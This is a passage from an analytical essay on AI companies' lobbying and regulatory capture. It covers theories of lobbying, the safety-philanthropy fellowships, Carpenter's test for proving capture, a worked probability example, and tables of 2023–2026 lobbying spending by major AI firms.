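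| Monitoring or recall duties that open models can't meet | Support if it sells closed models, oppose if it releases open ones |
| Fixed paperwork and audit costs | Accept |
| Fees or fines that rise with revenue | Oppose |
| Duties on companies that adapt its models | Support in place of duties on itself |

Small developers would probably take the opposite position on most of these clauses. A company that simply wants less regulation would probably oppose licences, audits and monitoring duties, and welcome exemptions that include it. A company sincerely worried about safety might support a licence as eagerly as one seeking protection from rivals, but it would probably also accept a generous exemption for small firms and duties that are expensive for itself.

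The clause on companies that adapt models is less useful for telling these motives apart. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study a developer that builds a general model and a company that adapts it for a particular field. In its model, badly designed minimum safety requirements can reduce overall safety, because the original developer does less safety work and relies on the work that the law demands of the other company. A developer could therefore support such a clause to burden other companies or just to save itself money. Its position on exemptions for small companies reveals more about its motive. The best evidence of that position is the wording it asked for in letters, proposed amendments and drafts, such as the federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in 2026.

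## The case that this is ordinary lobbying and sharing of expertise

A less suspicious view is that AI companies influence government much as airlines and drug makers do. They tell officials what they want and what they know, their opponents do the same, and elected politicians decide. On this view, even if companies aren't honest or public-spirited, officials decide better with the companies' information than without it, and rivals and critics stop any one company from getting its way too often.

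### Lobbying as help for allies

Researchers have repeatedly found that lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists mainly bought votes or changed minds, they would spend most of their time with undecided legislators instead. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this pattern by treating lobbying as free help for allies. Legislators care about more issues than they have staff to work on. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can give them research, draft amendments and news of how colleagues plan to vote.

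Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it a finished speech that saves the staff 10 hours. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the office divides the saved time in the same proportions as the rest, so AI gets 2 hours and other issues get 8. But most lobbying works like a matching grant, because the lobbyist's help depends on the office also putting in time. For example, an aide and a lobbyist might write an amendment together. Each hour the aide spends on AI then achieves more, so if the legislator is willing enough to trade progress on one issue for progress on another, the office will move hours from other issues to AI.

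The theory also explains why legislators meet with groups that have no money to give. Hall and Deardorff mention the Center for Science in the Public Interest, one of many groups whose research is useful to a sympathetic office. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists give the same kind of help to legislators who challenge an agency's decisions, so a developer unhappy with a testing body could help an ally in Congress question it.

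On this account, a senator who already wants AI rules and accepts drafting help from a company that also wants them is not trading policy for favours. However, Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that it is hard to infer what lobbying does from whether companies lobby friends or opponents. A legislator who looks like a natural ally may have been won over by an earlier favour.

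### How a biased adviser can improve a decision

According to the theory of informative lobbying, a biased lobbyist who knows more than an official can still improve the official's decision, as long as the official can check the lobbyist's claims or a rival has reason to contradict them.

Imagine a Senate aide considering a bill that would require companies to get outside tests before releasing an AI model. A developer's lobbyist shows the aide records proving that such tests delay a release by four weeks. If nobody else visits, the aide hears only about the delay. Then a safety group's lobbyist brings published results showing that outside testers found serious flaws in three of 20 models that had passed their developers' own tests. The developer's lobbyist returns with evidence that two of the three flaws appeared only when the testers had switched off the safeguards. The aide has now learned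 three relevant facts, and neither lobbyist had to be impartial to provide them.

This works because each fact helps one of the two sides. Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general condition is that, for every possible state of the world, somebody must want the official to know about it. If the same models were also wrongly rejecting people's benefit claims, neither lobbyist in the example would have much reason to mention it.

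Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a well-informed and sceptical official may not need competing lobbyists. If the official knows that a developer has tested its model for a certain danger, the developer's silence about the result is a bad sign, since a developer with a good result would show it. An official who doesn't know what to ask is in a weaker position, and competition among lobbyists doesn't generally solve that, although it can if their interests are opposed enough.

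There is some evidence of this in trade policy. American companies can ask Congress to suspend the tariff on an ingredient they import, and domestic producers of that ingredient can object. *Protection for Free* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examines such bills from 1999 to 2006 and finds that producers' objections made a suspension less likely, even after accounting for lobbying expenditure. This suggests that Congress was responding to information as well as money. But unlike a chemical company that a tariff bill would hurt, a person whom an AI system may harm in three years' time doesn't know to object.

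Testing strengthens the case for sharing expertise. A government specialist testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to know what safeguards the developer has added and how to turn them off. One who refused to talk to developers would be independent but would learn much less.

### Companies that lobby against each other

AI companies often give officials conflicting advice. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google did not all want the same things when the White House asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. Industry leaders disagreed more openly in July 2026. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) describes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta arguing that making models widely available is safer than leaving them to a few gatekeepers.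 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that help China build its models. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking Washington to create ways of slowing development if AI begins to escape human control.

Some of these disputes threaten a competitor's income. Amodei has visited Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending Nvidia's powerful chips to China, according to Digital Journal. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Amazon is both a rival of Anthropic and one of its investors. The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit its new model to about 20 approved partners. Both decisions went against leading developers, which would be surprising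 if those developers controlled the government.

Many other groups lobby too. Trade unions want protection for workers, and publishers want payment when developers train models on their articles and books. In July 2026 Public First Action, a safety group that Anthropic has funded, began a campaign to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 supporters of President Trump signed a letter from another group, Humans First, asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Ordinary interest groups hire well-connected lobbyists, and the article also relays a claim that the safety movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover".

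### Safety philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe have paid for some of the expertise inside government, and critics accuse them of a kind of capture too. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the role of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and counts AI risk among its priorities.

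Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did this through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who dealt with AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

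Some critics objected to the funder's financial ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Others, such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Hall and Deardorff's theory partly supports this concern, since free help on one subject can draw an office's time away from others.

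Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks but didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Several of the congressional offices said members or senior staff remained in charge of policy. Zwetsloot also argued that government needs its own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it.

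Such placements are common. TechCongress' *january 2026 congressional innovation fellows* lists an engineer on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff and a cryptographer in Senator Ron Wyden's office. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, says every fellow to complete the Horizon programme had stayed in policy or public service. That would reassure anyone who feared the programme was training company lobbyists, though a funder seeking lasting influence would hope for the same result.

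The financial objection is harder to dismiss. Moskovitz's promise to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy answers the suspicion of personal greed, but it leaves safety organisations with a stake in the company's success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two stock-market listings.

There is less evidence that the network wanted rules to protect Anthropic. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". A researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy was funding, did send a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft wasn't final and that funders couldn't influence its conclusions.

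According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" export controls and a forthcoming executive action. Heads of think tanks have reason to exaggerate their influence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep controls on chip exports, but the administration then rescinded a rule on them. This fits the idea that lobbying helps politicians who already agree and has little effect on others.

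Republican critics have made broader accusations. In 2025 David Sacks called public distrust of AI the product of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). Critics of the administration's attacks, quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), called them a distraction from growing public concern. Donors can pay for think tanks and campaigns, but that spending doesn't show that they caused the public's worries.

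### What rivals leave out

The informative-lobbying theory applies only when rivals disagree about the point at issue. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) found that consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. AI developers may disagree about open models but agree on matters that are more important to the public.

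By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported outside testing before release, rules confined to the most powerful models and a system led by the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differed over who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum. A senator who met all three would probably hear more about who should oversee AI than about whether a startup could afford certification. But the same evidence of danger may have convinced all three men, so their agreement isn't proof of a shared commercial plan.

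The industry's main election groups also agree about state laws. Stan (2026) says in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that they consistently want one national framework that overrides state rules. Anthropic also prefers a national standard, though it has backed state laws in the meantime. Much of the opposition to preemption therefore has to come from outside the industry, but it can succeed, as the Senate's vote against a moratorium showed.

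But outsiders usually have less money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found safety groups far behind the industry in fundraising, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports a jump in the companies' lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, told KERA News (2026) that election spending helps decide "who is at the table" when legislators write new laws. Public First Action replies that it has public opinion on its side, and polls do show broad support for AI safety measures, but public support doesn't give legislators help with drafting amendments. Hall and Deardorff themselves conclude that lobbying can make representation less equal without corrupting any legislator, because legislators give more time to the allies that can afford to help them.

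Some information is available to neither rivals nor the public. Axios reports that Altman's meetings with the administration in late July 2026 focused mainly on the capabilities of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model family. Competitors could describe their own models, but they couldn't run Astra to check his account. A sceptical official could treat gaps in that account as a warning only if they knew which tests OpenAI had done. Anyone who defends lobbying as a source of information therefore has good reason to want public testers with enough access and skill to verify companies' claims.

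### Observations that would count against this view

If lobbying is mostly help for allies, it should make sympathetic legislators work harder and leave committed opponents alone. Hall and Deardorff allow for persuasion when a legislator has weak views and a close public vote is coming. Their explanation would be much harder to defend if legislators with settled views repeatedly changed sides soon after a company lobbied them or threatened to spend against them, or if sympathetic offices regularly turned away well-informed groups that had no money. For the Horizon fellows, the equivalent would be senators repeatedly adopting the funder's positions after rejecting them.

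The informative-lobbying theory would be weaker if an agency's own specialists had checked a developer's objection to a test and found it false, and the agency had dropped the test anyway. It would also be weaker if several competing developers had known about a serious danger and none had told the government. A company getting what it asked for would not be enough evidence against the theory, because the company might have been right.

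## How to tell capture from the sharing of expertise

A company may get the rule it wanted because it captured the officials, because it gave them good advice, or because the officials had already planned that rule. The result looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires a standard of proof for capture and a way to weigh the many pieces of evidence that fall short of it.

### Carpenter's standard

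Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, calls the evidentiary standards of research on capture "rather low". In the same book, Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that argument or evidence could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
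3. Show that the industry acted, and intended, to bring about the move, and that its efforts could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a draft law requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the final law has no such clause. A critic might argue that the public is safer when the government hears of incidents quickly, because officials can then warn other developers. That account is defeasible, since a trial in which almost every report was a false alarm would count against it. The claim that the public interest is whatever developers oppose is not defeasible, because no evidence could count against it. Comparing the draft with the final law shows that policy moved. For the third step, the critic needs evidence such as a letter from a developer asking for the clause to be deleted, dated before the deletion.

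Developers had a motive to avoid the work, but a motive isn't enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character who remarks that every death is suspicious "if one looked only at motive".

Carpenter and Moss write that an industry must "knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. Read strictly, that would clear a company whose executives sincerely thought the reporting clause was useless, no matter how much harm deleting it did. But their third requirement seems to require only that the industry intend the policy change. The weaker reading is easier to apply, because letters and proposed amendments show what a company wanted, while its executives' private beliefs rarely leave a record.

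Carpenter and Moss describe a study that meets all three requirements as the "gold standard", and say researchers who miss one should be careful about what they claim to have shown. Their closest American example is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated. Even in the board's case, Carpenter and Moss find the industry's action and intent hard to prove.

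*Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (Yackee, 2013) defines capture as control of an agency's policy decisions by an outside group. Influence is therefore necessary for capture but not sufficient, because a company can affect a decision without controlling it. The same test applies to trade unions, safety charities and philanthropic funders, which could also capture an agency.

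### Why agreement proves little

Stigler advised researchers to find out who gained from a regulation and infer that the gain was its purpose. Critics of big business have reasoned similarly. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) quotes a report on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, which claimed that when the law allows discretion, "industry, not the consumer, benefits". The economist Roger Noll pointed out that anyone who looks for winners will find them, because every regulation moves money from some people to others.

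Carpenter lists reasons other than capture why a decision may match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing the public, they may have sensible grounds for treating some firms differently, or the public and the industry may want the same thing.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows with a mathematical model that even a neutral regulator can favour large companies. In the model, a regulator such as the FDA observes trials of a new drug. The harm observed by time t is

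X(t) = µt + σz(t)

where µ is the drug's true rate of harm, σ measures how erratic the results are, and z(t) is random noise. The regulator can't see µ directly and has to estimate it as results come in. Approval is hard to reverse, and approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, so waiting for more data has some value. But patients who want the drug make delay costly as well. The regulator approves once the benefit of doing so exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting.

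In a model of drug approval where no company has more political influence than another, the regulator still decides sooner on drugs from companies that have submitted many before. It knows these companies better, so it has less to learn by waiting. This holds even if a company's reputation for safety is below average. Early drugs for a disease also get quicker approval than later ones, even when the later ones are better, because the regulator wants to satisfy organised patients. A researcher who looked only at approval times would therefore find the advantage for large, old firms that capture theory predicts.

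When a rule matches a company's wishes, a researcher can learn from the match only with a counterfactual, an estimate of what officials would have done if the company had stayed silent. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. It would probably have done so without any pressure from existing stations, although writers have often blamed stations that wanted fewer competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in the conclusion of their book that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and protect the quality of existing broadcasts.

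For an AI bill, the counterfactual might come from an earlier draft, a written recommendation by officials, or a similar bill in a place where the company didn't lobby. None of these is perfect. Legislators sometimes put strict clauses in a first draft so they can concede them later, and a company may not lobby elsewhere because it expects the bill there to fail.

The counterfactual also has to be realistic. Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in complex fields even a regulator pursuing the public interest needs specialised information from business, so its decisions may seem to favour business. The result can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. A testing body that relies on a developer's incomplete account of its own safeguards may look weak compared with a regulator that has complete information, but no such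 regulator was available.

### Weighing evidence that falls short of proof

Most evidence can't settle whether a case is capture or expertise-sharing, meaning help from industry that improves a public decision without diverting it from public aims. The strength of a sign as evidence of capture depends on how much more likely it is under capture than under expertise-sharing. A sign that is common in both cases is weak evidence, even if it looks bad.

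In a hypothetical set of 900 disputes over AI rules, developers captured the decision in 300 and only shared expertise in the other 600. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these disputes should put the chance of capture at one in three.

The observer then learns that the office in charge hired someone from a developer. Suppose this happens in 90% of the 300 captured disputes, and in 80% of the 600 others because offices need people who understand the technology. That leaves 270 captured disputes and 480 others, so the chance of capture rises only from 33% to 36%.

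Next, a clause disappears from the draft after private meetings with the developer, and nobody gives a public reason. Suppose this happens in half of the captured disputes and a tenth of the others. That leaves 135 captured disputes and 48 others, so the chance of capture rises to about 74%.

| What the observer knows (invented figures) | Captured | Expertise-sharing | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
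| Nothing yet | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| A hire from a developer | 270 | 480 | 36% |
| The hire, and a clause deleted without a public reason | 135 | 48 | 74% |

The same calculation works with odds. The odds of capture start at 1 to 2. The hire multiplies them by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the deletion multiplies them by 0.5/0.1, or 5, which gives about 2.8 to 1. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios.

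Evidence must also be able to lower suspicion. If the clause had survived, or if officials had publicly explained its deletion, 135 captured disputes and 432 others would remain, and the chance of capture would fall from 36% to about 24%.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability of capture. Someone who started at one in ten would finish at about 38% after the same hire and deletion. The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, but an office that hires from developers may also meet them more often and delete more clauses afterwards without being captured. If unexplained deletions happened in a fifth, rather than a tenth, of the disputes that involved a hire but no capture, the original starting probability would lead to a final figure of only 58%. Similarly, three news reports about one meeting count as one sign.

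Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI policy, so a percentage for a real bill would be falsely precise. The comparison is still useful for ranking evidence, because a critic who makes it has to consider how often the same thing happens without capture.

### What to look for in each channel

Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that society has never agreed on the warning signs of capture. He also couldn't find an ideal auditor, because courts are poorly suited to the job, inspectors general are busy, and universities increasingly depend on money from companies and governments. The table below lists possible warning signs, based on what each view of industry influence predicts.

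| Channel | If developers weaken rules | If large developers shut out rivals | If this is lobbying and expertise-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Legislators with settled views drop safety duties after donations or threats | Recipients begin to support licences or fixed costs that hurt the donor's rivals | Money goes to legislators who already agreed, and their positions don't change |
| Staff | Former employees overrule colleagues to relax developers' duties | Former employees favour their old company over its competitors | Former employees stay out of decisions on their old company, or go against it about as often as colleagues do |
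| Access | Developers can block a test or bury a bad result | One developer's methods become compulsory, and rivals struggle to get an assessment | Overseers choose the tests, publish bad results and check what developers tell them |
| Bill text | Duties disappear after private meetings, without a public reason | New duties fall on small or open developers, in wording that a large one supplied | Changes respond to evidence that outsiders can inspect, and officials explain them |

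High spending, a famous former employer and a friendly dinner don't appear in the table, because all three views predict them.

A private meeting is also weak evidence of capture by itself. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2011) examines how 133 interested parties took part in 19 rulemakings at seven American transport agencies before the agencies published their proposals. Off-the-record conversations sometimes changed the proposals, even after the study accounted for more open forms of participation. But officials also benefit from these conversations, because they get technical data and learn who will object.

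The law also requires less openness at this early stage. Once an agency has published a proposal, courts expect it to consider and answer public comments, and some departments put a summary of any private contact in the public file. No similar requirements apply before publication. An unexplained change is therefore more suspicious after publication than before it, when officials often don't explain anything.

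Public explanations can also overstate a company's influence, because an agency may discuss a company's letter at length without giving the company anything it asked for. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, which Love interprets as a way to build a record that will survive in court.

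It also matters who else wanted a change. In their study of more than 1,500 regulations that went through White House review, Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to have the most influence when different groups agreed. If a developer, its rivals and its critics all ask for the same edit, it is hard to attribute it to the developer.

### When the public interest is in dispute

Someone who shares Dickinson's preference for existing general law could think that deleting a reporting duty for AI developers brings the law closer to the public interest. A supporter of the duty would think the opposite, though the two might agree on every fact about who met whom. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* observes that researchers have looked for an objective way to identify capture but have not found one, because the definition of capture rests on value judgements.

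An investigator can't avoid making a value judgement about what serves the public interest, but can state it before finding out who won, and then see whether the conclusion holds under a different view of the public interest. A safety campaigner and a free-market economist would probably both object to a clause that exempts one named company, so a charge of capture wouldn't depend much on politics. If only one of them objects, the investigator should report that the company had influence and that people disagree about whether that influence did harm. An amendment that keeps safety reports secret goes against legislators' own stated aim if they passed the act to give the public access to those reports.

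### Rules that nobody proposes

Influence is hardest to see when it stops an idea before anyone publishes it. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision making" in the 1960s. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objected that the concept confused covert control with a more general bias, and that researchers could investigate the same thing by studying decisions. This suggests that anyone who claims a company kept an AI policy proposal off the agenda should be able to name an event, such as an official shelving a draft or a sponsor withdrawing after a lobbyist's warning. Without such an event, the proposal may just have lacked supporters.

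The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes a study by Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese that compared lobbying with rulemaking at 69 federal agencies from 2008 to 2014. An increase of one standard deviation in business lobbying was associated with 25% fewer proposed rules. An agency was nearly certain to withdraw a proposal if businesses had lobbied the agency heavily before its release and then opposed it.

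Acs and Coglianese interpret this as intimidation, because lobbying reveals which businesses could fight the agency in Congress or the courts. That is plausible, but some businesses may have persuaded agencies that a rule was a mistake, and the published correlations don't distinguish persuasion from fear. Yackee also found some evidence that private conversations led agencies to abandon rules. But every rule in that sample had reached a first public notice, so the study couldn't detect ideas that agencies dropped before then.

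A bill's failure is particularly weak evidence of capture, since most bills fail. To use invented figures again, if 95% of bills fail without capture and 99% fail with it, one failure would raise the chance of capture only from 33% to 34%.

### Bodies with short records

Capture requires a repeated pattern of favoring developers, which is hard to show for bodies that opened in 2023 or later because they have made few contested decisions. Suppose a fair overseer sides with developers in half of its contested decisions and a captured one in 90%. One decision for a developer then multiplies the odds of capture by 1.8, and six in a row multiply them by about 34. But six such decisions could share an innocent cause, such as a staff shortage that leads an overseer to drop six difficult tests without any developer asking it to.

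A critic can still apply Carpenter's three requirements to a single decision and conclude that industry won it against the public interest, but should judge more decisions before calling the whole body captured. A single statute may do lasting damage, because one vote can set policy for a decade.

### Industry or politicians?

An agency may also favour an industry because elected politicians want it to. The Minerals Management Service, which issued permits for American offshore drilling, looked like an obvious case of capture. Its staff had been involved in bribery, excessive gift exchange, drug use and sexual misconduct with people from the industry. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig caught fire, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

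*Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan 2014) notes that most observers asked why industry had captured the agency, and gave less thought to how far it had done so or whether capture explained the spill. According to Moss and Carpenter, Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency in the industry's favour and given it potentially incompatible aims. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about the spill, argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. So even when officials have committed misconduct, it may not be the main reason for a policy.

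Timing helps show whether politicians or companies drove a policy change. If the change comes when a new government takes office, and its leaders promised it before companies asked for it, the politicians probably drove it. But a company may have paid to help elect them, so the investigator also has to check whether they held that position before the company gave the money. If officials reverse a decision under the same government a week after a developer's visit, the developer more likely drove the change. A government that repeatedly overrules a company is unlikely to be under its control.

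Companies can also serve the regulator. Williamson (2024) examined energy-efficiency rulemakings filed between 1998 and 2016, and the results fitted capture theory less well than the idea that private parties were acting as the regulator's agents. An AI developer that signs a voluntary agreement or lends engineers to a government may likewise be giving in to pressure, so close cooperation doesn't show which side has more influence over the other.

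## Does lobbying and election spending buy AI policy?

The steep rise in AI companies' political spending since 2023 does not by itself show that the industry is buying policy, though critics often cite the totals as proof. A company may spend more because officials are turning against it, and a candidate it backs may have been certain to win anyway.

### What six companies spent on lobbying

The table gives spending on lobbying the US federal government, in millions of dollars. Most of the annual totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

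| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | share of 7.5 |
| Anthropic | none | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | share of 7.5 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.25 in April–June alone | share of 7.5 |
| Meta | about 19 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Google | about 14 | 14.8 | 16.6 (13.1 on a narrower count) | 6.5 (narrower count) | no figure |
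| Microsoft | about 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5 | no figure |

The 2024 figures are calculated from the percentage changes the two organisations reported, and the 2023 figures for Meta, Google and Microsoft are rounded from federal filings. The half-year totals for OpenAI, Google and Microsoft come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. The figure for Meta's latest quarter comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

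Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the newer companies. Anthropic spent about four times as much in 2025 as in 2024, and passed its 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI still spend far less than Meta, which spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

POGO's figure of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia covers the third quarter of 2026 and probably isn't comparable with the rest of the table. POGO says this is 22% more than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. But Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI in the second quarter, a total of $4.4 million.

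The most likely reason is that POGO added the fees of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own reported spending. A company with its own lobbyists has to report all its lobbying costs, including what it pays outside firms, and those firms also report what each client paid them. Adding the two sets of reports together counts some dollars twice. Ithildin, an anonymous research site, added them for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 and got $6.95 million, 39% more than the $5.01 million in OpenAI's own reports. POGO's implied total for the second quarter is also 39% above Issue One's. If the gap was the same in the third quarter, the three companies' own reports totaled about $5.4 million. The growth that POGO found would still be real, as long as it counted every quarter the same way.

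Google's totals differ for a similar reason. Issue One counts $16.6 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2025, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $13.1 million. Issue One probably includes more of Alphabet's subsidiaries or outside firms.

### What the totals leave out

A large company's lobbying report doesn't divide its spending by subject. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Most of the $6 million Meta spent that quarter could have gone to AI or to child safety. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is easier to interpret because AI is their whole business, though their lobbying covers copyright, military procurement and health care as well as safety rules.

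Counting lobbyists avoids some of this problem. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, which was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street* that 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists were companies or their trade groups. This supports the complaint that officials hear mostly from business, but many of those businesses don't build AI models. The software company Intuit, for example, had 51 AI lobbyists, close to Meta's 55.

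Some groups lobby against AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. One lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that there is "no such thing as an AI client" because every client now has an interest in AI.

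The reports also omit a lot of paid influence. Bloomberg Government describes a defence company, TurbineOne, that pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on how to talk about AI. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees. Public relations, grants to think tanks and issue advertising can also go unreported. A company like Meta therefore spends less on AI lobbying than its reported total, but more than that total on influence overall.

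### Why spending may follow trouble

Anthropic's record lobbying quarters coincided with some of its worst defeats. In early 2026 it was fighting the Pentagon over which military uses of its models to allow. Axios reports that Anthropic took models offline and rushed to negotiate after the June export controls. The company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying that quarter. Its lobbying did not prevent either dispute, and the disputes are probably one reason for the spending.

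Issue One looks at the industry as a whole and draws the opposite conclusion. It says the companies' 2025 spending "paid off" and lists President Trump's December order against state AI laws among their biggest wins. The order was close to what many of them wanted, but the administration had attacked regulation since its first day and might have issued it without any lobbying. Issue One doesn't estimate how likely that was.

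*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), estimated the return on lobbying for a 2004 law that let American multinationals bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies that had lobbied for the law saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. But the study looked at a campaign that succeeded and credited lobbying with the entire saving, which assumes Congress would not have passed the tax break otherwise.

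Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided this problem by including failures. The study covered all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress, along with the energy industry's lobbying. It used a game-theoretic model in which supporters and opponents choose how much to spend on changing a policy's chance of enactment. It estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on that chance, yet earned an average return of more than 130%.

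Both findings can be true because a rule can cost a company far more than lobbying against it. Suppose a rule would cost a company $1 billion, and $1 million of lobbying lowers the chance of that rule by only 0.23 percentage points. The lobbying reduces the company's expected loss by $2.3 million, a return of 130%. But in more than 99% of cases, it makes no difference to whether the rule passes. A frontier developer could sensibly spend far more than it does now and still rarely change a law.

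*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington through interviews with lobbyists and officials. The richer side did not win much more often than the poorer one, partly because wealthy groups often lobbied on both sides. Defenders of existing policy had the strongest advantage, and on about six in ten issues nothing had changed after four years. AI companies have this advantage when they oppose new federal duties, but it works against them when they ask Congress to override state laws.

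### Three sources of election money

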